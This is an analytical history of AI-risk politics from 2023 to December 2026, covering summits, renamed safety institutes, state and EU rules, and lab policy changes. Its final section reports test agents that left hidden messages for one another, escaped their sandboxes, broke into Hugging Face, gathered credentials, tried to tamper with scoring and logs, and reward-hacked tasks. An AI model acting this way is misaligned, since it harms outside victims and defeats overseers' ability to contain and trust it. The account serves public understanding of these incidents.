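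Sunak went no further than setting up the institute. Shortly before the summit he said companies should not be "marking their own homework", a concern that OpenAI's board crisis made more pressing a few weeks later. But in the same speech he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws about something people did not yet understand. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules. Attention to AI risk therefore grew much more in 2023 than binding decisions did.

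### The charge of distraction

Many researchers and campaigners thought that governments had taken up the wrong dangers. On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about people AI had already harmed. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health insurance plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" CSIS describes her remarks as a diplomatic version of the common criticism that companies had captured the idea of AI safety and drawn politicians' attention away from discrimination and job losses.

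Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a longer version of the case in *AI going rogue?*. They argue that the story of catastrophic AI creates "political lock-in effects". Politicians and the public have limited attention, they reason, so any attention given to one possible future must come from another future or from a present problem. They cite von der Leyen's speech, the appointment of computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to help lead work on the European Union's code of practice, and a Californian bill that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from future models.

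A review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI found that almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. Many of the papers treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. This is a serious criticism of that literature, but it provides little evidence about whether lock-in has occurred, because the quality of an argument doesn't determine whether it distracts people or does political harm.

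The political examples do not fully support Bareis and colleagues' argument. They show that the idea of catastrophe reached powerful people, but not that those people then became unable to change course. California's governor vetoed the bill, and Britain and the United States later renamed their safety institutes. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of regulating AI on those grounds. Still, their general worry fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that institutions built during a burst of attention shape policy long after the attention fades.

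Talk of extinction is a distraction only if it causes the neglect of present harms that critics complain about. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Critics often say that warnings of extinction attract investment by making AI sound powerful. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did bring in money, critics would need further evidence that this left present harms unaddressed.

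Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

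Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide between the two.

The experiment is weaker evidence about governments than about individuals. Someone answering a survey can express concern about ten dangers without giving anything up, but a minister has to choose which meetings to attend and which bill to introduce first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how institutions set their agendas, spend money and choose experts. Baumgartner and Jones's theory gives a particular reason for caution about applying the result to governments, because it holds that macropolitics can deal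 with only a few issues at a time.

Governments have limited attention, but the attention they give to AI risk may come from issues such as crime or transport rather than from other concerns about AI. A politician who starts to think about AI for one reason may also go on to think about it for others. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models, and the EU's AI Act also covers both kinds of danger. These cases suggest that the two concerns can advance together when a government is drafting a long document.

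The critics have better evidence in the case of summits, where seats are limited. Most of the civil society organisations that had come for the summit were not invited and met separately at the British Library in London, while the companies building frontier models met ministers at Bletchley Park.

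## Competing images and new venues, January 2024 to June 2026

The governments that met at Bletchley Park met again as expected, but the word "safety" was gone from the summit's title by 2025 and from its declaration by 2026. During these years, most national leaders lost interest in AI risk or began to describe it as something else. But state legislators and European officials kept writing rules, and by June 2026 frontier labs had more legal duties than when attention peaked in 2023.

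### From Bletchley to Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, mostly kept to the British agenda. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI had written the year before.

Eight months later, Donald Trump returned to the White House. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Biden had imposed the reporting duty on frontier labs by order, so Trump could remove it without Congress. Leicht (2024) had warned a month earlier, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, that the order was in danger because safety advocates had not protected it from hostile politicians.

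The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's order "dangerous", referring to the danger of government control to American companies rather than the danger of AI to people. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

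At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that American AI should remain the world's standard, that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, that AI must be free from ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He also argued that restrictions would unfairly help the companies that already led the field.

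Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). If AI is a contest, every precaution is a disadvantage when rivals don't take it too. Vance also spoke of danger, but he expected it to come from other countries. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* reports that he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI for surveillance and censorship, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft.

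The change extended beyond the United States. President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, also urged Europe to deregulate and advertised France's clean electricity to companies that wanted to build data centres. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union supported the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said, among other reasons, that the text did not deal adequately with national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about dangerous AI.

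The Delhi summit of February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India wanted to discuss what AI could do for poorer countries. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) covers seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to AI. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

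| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Main agenda | Risks from frontier models | AI in the public interest, investment and sustainability | Development, access and economic growth |
| Treatment of danger in the declaration | Possible "catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | Safety and security among several aims | Security as a basis for trust in AI |
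| Original signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| United States and Britain | Both signed | Neither signed | Both signed |

The table somewhat exaggerates the change. A summit's host largely chooses its agenda, and India had reasons to emphasise development whatever it thought of AI risk. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also began with AI's benefits and mentioned the needs of developing countries. But it described work on the dangers of frontier models as "especially urgent", and the governments in Delhi did not repeat that statement.

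Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests several reasons for the shift, including new governments, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition. These are hard to separate. Trump's election brought in officials who disliked regulation, but Macron had been president of France throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released a model in January 2025 that rivalled leading American ones, which made the idea of a race easier to believe.

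### Safety becomes security

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who announced the change, had demanded binding rules from Rishi Sunak while in opposition. By June 2026 the Labour government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, so the government was now seeking help from a company whose models it tested.

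Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. This has some support, since in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Kyle's announcement had not mentioned loss of control, but the institute's researchers were evidently still thinking about it.

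The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. He told the centre to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. People can already test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they cannot yet demonstrate the risk that a more capable model would escape human control.

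Carvao (2025) reads the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the same core mission under a new name. Both are partly right. The centre stayed inside the same standards agency and remained the place where companies could have their models tested, but it described the purpose of the tests more narrowly.

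Innovation and competition were older images. Schiff had found that innovation dominated the American government's strategy documents before 2021, so in the United States it had returned after a short interruption. The security image was more useful to people worried about AI risk, because it gave officials who disliked talk of extinction a reason to keep funding the laboratories and staff that dated from 2023. But it left no obvious place in the official description of the work for dangers without a human enemy, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal.

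### California tries twice

California took up binding rules while Biden was still president. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, directly addressed catastrophic "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with investors and some academics who feared it would stop developers from publishing their models. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did damage in hospitals or power grids.

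Leicht argues more generally that such bills are vulnerable because companies feel the costs at once, while the benefit, if the law works, is harm prevented years later. He adds that vivid warnings are needed to win support for such a bill but can hurt its supporters afterwards. Some officials had expected AI-assisted biological attacks sooner than the evidence justified, and they trusted safety advocates less when early tests found limited danger.

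Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies more open about their precautions. He signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The table compares the two bills with the later New York law and the European rules.

| | Main target | Main duties | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models that took over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | Write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down | Yes, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
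| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
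| EU rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | The strictest duties apply to models presumed to pose a systemic risk, above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

SB 53 still covered catastrophic risk, which it defined to include the risk that a model evades its developer's control and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage. Loss of control therefore entered state law, although federal officials had left it out of their list of demonstrable risks. But Californian politicians mostly presented SB 53 as a transparency law that would also keep the state's AI industry strong, and Anthropic endorsed it.

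The same legislature and governor decided both times, so a change of venue does not explain the different outcome in California. The new image probably helped, but the new bill also required much less. The leading companies had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, and the maximum penalty for a breach of SB 53 was $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for its strictest rules.

### The fight over state laws

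In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. This was venue shopping, because a company that expected to lose in the California or New York legislature might do better in Congress. Congress had no AI law of its own to replace the state laws the bill would have blocked.

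The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. AI risk was only a small part of the reason. Governors of both parties wanted to keep their powers, and some Republicans wanted to protect children online or musicians whose voices AI could copy. They could agree that states should be allowed to act without agreeing on what AI might do.

Trump tried another route in December. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws his officials considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey SB 53 when it took effect a few weeks later.

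New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act the same month. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul agreed to sign after legislators accepted changes that brought the bill close to SB 53. She and its sponsors presented the act as giving the public protection that the federal government had failed to provide.

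New York's decision to copy California is significant because American states had not obviously copied one another on AI before. In the podcast interview *Making AI policy* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi discusses a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, which found no statistical sign that a law in one state made a law in another more likely. By 2025 there was at least one clear case of copying, the kind of positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts. It is only one case, though, and both states had Democratic governors and legislatures.

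### Brussels keeps its timetable

European legislators settled the AI Act in 2024, before the mood in Paris changed, and the text set the dates when its rules would take effect. The duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. These developers must all document their models, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data, unless an exemption applies. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk have further duties, listed in the table.

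Officials and independent experts turned these general duties into a more detailed code of practice, which they published in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires them to consider four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

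In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. From 2 August 2026 it could demand information, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were much stronger than any American state had over frontier models.

The image behind the European rules was product safety, the idea that a company should check a product before selling it and answer for the result. "Systemic risk" extended that idea to dangers too widespread to belong to a single product. Competition was a strong rival image even in Brussels. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, but not the main duties on the most capable models. The delay would postpone protection from present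 harms. Critics had feared that attention to catastrophe would displace such protection, but the Commission's stated concern was the burden on business.

Leicht doubted that the Act would matter much, because it was unpopular in the countries most important to European AI and because Europe's role in AI was shrinking. But that shrinking role may make the Act matter more, since a government with few frontier labs has less to lose by regulating them and American companies still want European customers.

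### How AI became partisan

Early state laws had often passed with votes from both parties. To find out why, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states completed their survey. The results below show the percentage of each party's respondents who agreed.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
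| Prefers formal regulation by government | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of military autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

Members of both parties were worried about AI in general but divided when it touched a subject on which they already disagreed. About 65% of all respondents preferred to start regulating immediately rather than wait. But Republicans were 31 percentage points less willing to increase the government's AI expertise, and they gave much more weight to private companies' views.

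The response rate was about 2%, and people who answer a long survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so one person's answer can move the Democratic figure by more than two points. Nobody answered from California, the state with the most influence over frontier labs.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four sets of debates that ended in laws. One was in Idaho in 2019, where a Republican proposed rules for programs that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill at first required proof that a program was free of bias. Some committee members denied that there was racial bias to correct, and a representative of defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Its sponsor dropped the requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the programs worked. The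 bill then passed unanimously. The trade association for bail insurers had helped to draft the bill, because programs that recommended release threatened its members' business.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had asked the legislature to reject or greatly change it, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had spoken in favor of it. A year later, some of the Republicans who had opposed it supported a bill to limit facial recognition by schools and police. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses testified against it.

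Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Advocates attach an issue to a different policy field, with its own specialists, loyalties and usual arguments. Unlike venue shopping, this does not require a different institution. Colorado's legislature voted on both bills, but it treated one as a dispute over insurance and race and the other partly as a question about technology in schools. A new issue is especially suited to this tactic because nobody has yet decided which policy field it belongs to.

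The idea is useful, but the cases do not show how much the choice of subsystem mattered. The two Colorado bills also differed in their witnesses, opponents and effects on business. All four cases ended in a law, so they cannot show whether the same tactics often failed. Parinandi's study gives some independent support for the partisan pattern. It found that Democrats supported consumer-protection AI bills more than Republicans did, but it found no clear difference between the parties on bills promoting the industry.

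None of the four laws concerned AI risk, and the data stop in 2022. Jacobson and colleagues base their claim that the period of cooperation later narrowed on newer polling and events such as Vance's speech, not on their own survey. Still, the idea fits what happened afterwards. Kyle attached AI risk to national security and crime. SB 53 requires companies to send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Whittlestone similarly advises advocates to propose measures that reduce AI risk and also serve another goal, such as preparing for attacks on infrastructure, provided that goal is genuine.

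### Companies withdraw promises and fund candidates

The frontier labs became more cautious about promising to pause development. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its 2023 pledge to pause training if safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

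Anthropic reasoned that if careful companies stop and others do not, the least careful ones will set the pace. That argument, if correct, applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, however, governments had not introduced rules that would stop everyone at once, and a pause had become much more expensive.

SB 53 did not prevent this. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which makes the developer's promises enforceable, but it does not specify what those promises must be. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

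Companies and investors also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 and raised about $125 million that year. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

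The politics differed from those of the Colorado debate on facial recognition, in which the only AI company to testify had little lobbying experience. Frontier labs and their investors were now funding opposite sides, which makes a single policy monopoly less likely.

### A closed window or a new equilibrium

Leicht made the best early case that an opportunity had passed. In December 2024, he saw a failed bill in California, an executive order under threat and a well-organised opposition that would act faster next time. He thought advocates should have concentrated on the safety institutes, which had required little political capital and could build expertise until the danger was easier to see.

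He was right about the executive order and mostly right about the institutes, which survived under new names. He was too pessimistic about legislation. California and New York both passed laws within about a year despite the opposition he described, though only after the sponsors removed the power to block a release from their bills. The laws support part of his argument, because legislators accepted disclosure duties much more readily than limits on what companies could build.

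The other reading is that the attention of 2023 produced a new equilibrium with more rules than before. Baumgartner and Jones expect institutions to outlast the excitement that creates them. European officials, for example, gained the power to fine AI companies more than a year after European leaders had begun to talk mainly about competitiveness. Legislatures also take time to act, so some laws will arrive after attention has peaked.

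By June 2026 national attention to AI risk had fallen, but the rules were still being fought over and had hardly been tested, so it was too early to call the arrangement a stable equilibrium. SB 53 had been in force for six months, the RAISE Act had not taken effect, and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone over a general-purpose model. The president was trying to overturn state laws, and both sides were spending money to influence congressional elections. Officials in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels also described AI risk in different ways, so there was no settled policy image to support a stable arrangement.

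Whittlestone expected political interest to rise again, perhaps after a startling new capability or a prominent failure. She advised people to draft regulations before governments were willing to pass them.

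## Breaches by AI agents and renewed government attention, July to December 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

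The breach helped revive political interest in AI risk. By early December the subject had reached the White House, the Federal Trade Commission and the congressional elections. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and most of the measures governments and companies had taken in response were voluntary.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent (a copy of a model that can operate a computer by itself) worked on its own task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. They ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, because the testers wanted to see what the models could do.

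OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. During training, agents began leaving messages for one another in a piece of shared software, and then found a way to reach the internet through it. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the software, which unintentionally erased the messages, and resumed testing, but within days the agents had another message board.

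OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach.

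Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI conducting an independent investigation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and even tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, this effort was pointless because the scoring program did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

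Other companies had similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists an incident at Meta.

### From a forecast to a record

Until that summer, warnings that AI might escape control were forecasts, and sceptics could answer that nothing of the kind had happened. Afterwards, the argument was partly about what had happened and why. In 2025 the American commerce secretary had told the government's AI testers to study "demonstrable risks", which left out loss of control. A year later, OpenAI itself wrote that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

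Some of the agents' behaviour closely matched what earlier writers had predicted. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as Omohundro had predicted that machines would collect resources. The cheating was reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016.

The evidence for the more frightening predictions is weaker. OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was going on. Some agents on the board refused to take part, and one of them called the intrusion clearly unethical. OpenAI estimates that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Its existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day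 before the breach. OpenAI ran these checks on itself after the event and has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed, but the results suggest a failure to use existing monitoring, which is a more ordinary danger than a machine that can't be stopped.

People drew different lessons from the same facts. Fortune (2026) reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That may reassure anyone who expected malice, but Wiener's bottle factory example had already shown that a machine can do harm without it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the company's failure to act, which frames the breach as corporate negligence. A week later, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay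 inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to solve this. Negligence would call for punishing or supervising the company, but if nobody can reliably contain such agents, the remedy may be to build them more slowly.

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to choose between these readings. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI, from the victim and from three researchers who had six days to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent investigations of such incidents, in which researchers could run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

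### The companies slow down

Employees of AI companies supported the cause in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter could not bind their employers, but staff have some power over a frontier lab. In 2023, Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive after most of its employees threatened to quit over his dismissal.

The companies' own decisions had the quickest effects. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned training run remained on hold. It lifted the hold two days after publishing its account of the attack. In September another agent got past the limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again, this time without a fixed end date. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

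In 2023 the leading labs ignored an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Three years later, one of them stopped some of its training, at considerable cost, because of something its models had done.

Dario Amodei argued for a slower pace across the industry in an essay that September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry work together to govern the speed of AI development, and that the United States cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, but neither man wanted to stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

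According to the sequel, Anthropic will also act alone by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

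The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Amodei's offer absurdly small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After seeing the numbers, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If it takes six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment. A voluntary delay can hardly be long if rivals do not join in, but that is also a reason to doubt that voluntary delays can do much.

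OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accept that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The image of responsible development had survived the breaches, but it now included limits on capability.

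AI companies also take a legal risk by acting together. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing them of coordinating to "pace" development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Only a government could give the companies a clear right to slow down together.

### The White House Accord

In June, before the attack, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of what they could do in cyberattacks. The breaches strengthened a concern that his officials already had.

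Diplomats took up the subject in September. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, which can bind governments, but the briefing imposed no obligations on them. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Neither the briefing nor the agreement imposed obligations on frontier labs.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, and nor did Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In a single page, the signatories promise four layers of control:

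- technical controls during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This adds to the administration's "demonstrable risks" of 2025 by covering models that do damage without being told to. Officials could accept this danger without adopting Bostrom's language, because it looked like a security breach and had already happened.

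But the accord is weak as policy. It appoints no common auditor and sets no method of testing, so each company can choose its own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but there is no legal penalty for breaking it. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the directors' committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word.

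### An image of promise

Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and the accord was part of a rival policy image in which AI is a national triumph that its makers can oversee themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The president also tried to change AI's image by renaming it. On the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, saying that the new term captured the technology's promise. In one poll, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new name. The new name was poorly suited to reassuring people, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had tied the word to human extinction. It was also the word the government's opponents used for what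 they wanted to prohibit. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a law to ban superintelligence altogether, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a more serious objection to new rules, warning that companies could use safety fears to lobby for regulations that keep smaller competitors out. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes this warning and the investigation he opened into leading AI companies over unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The investigation is consistent with his objection to new rules, because existing law may be enough to deal with the breaches if they were misconduct.

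The investigation has the most legal force of any federal response so far, because the commission can compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But the commission is enforcing existing rules, and by early December it had announced no findings. The investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have been its only cause. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, and there was a hearing in Australia. Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, including Ferguson, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by early February 2027.

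### Bills, elections and committee chairs

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing another. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress while the president remained opposed to regulation.

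The Sanders and Casar bill would go furthest. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to suspend advanced development until the department had set safety requirements. Regulators could break up companies that disobeyed, and courts could send their executives to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. A major difficulty would be defining superintelligence precisely enough for a court to tell when a company had built it.

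Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a joint effort by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan has been rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build AI. The new version would override only weaker state laws, whereas the House tried in 2025 to block most state AI laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices could have given this answer without having an opinion about AI escaping control. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict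 data centres. These measures were binding, but they dealt with buildings, power and water, and any resulting reduction in the number of models frontier labs train would be a side effect.

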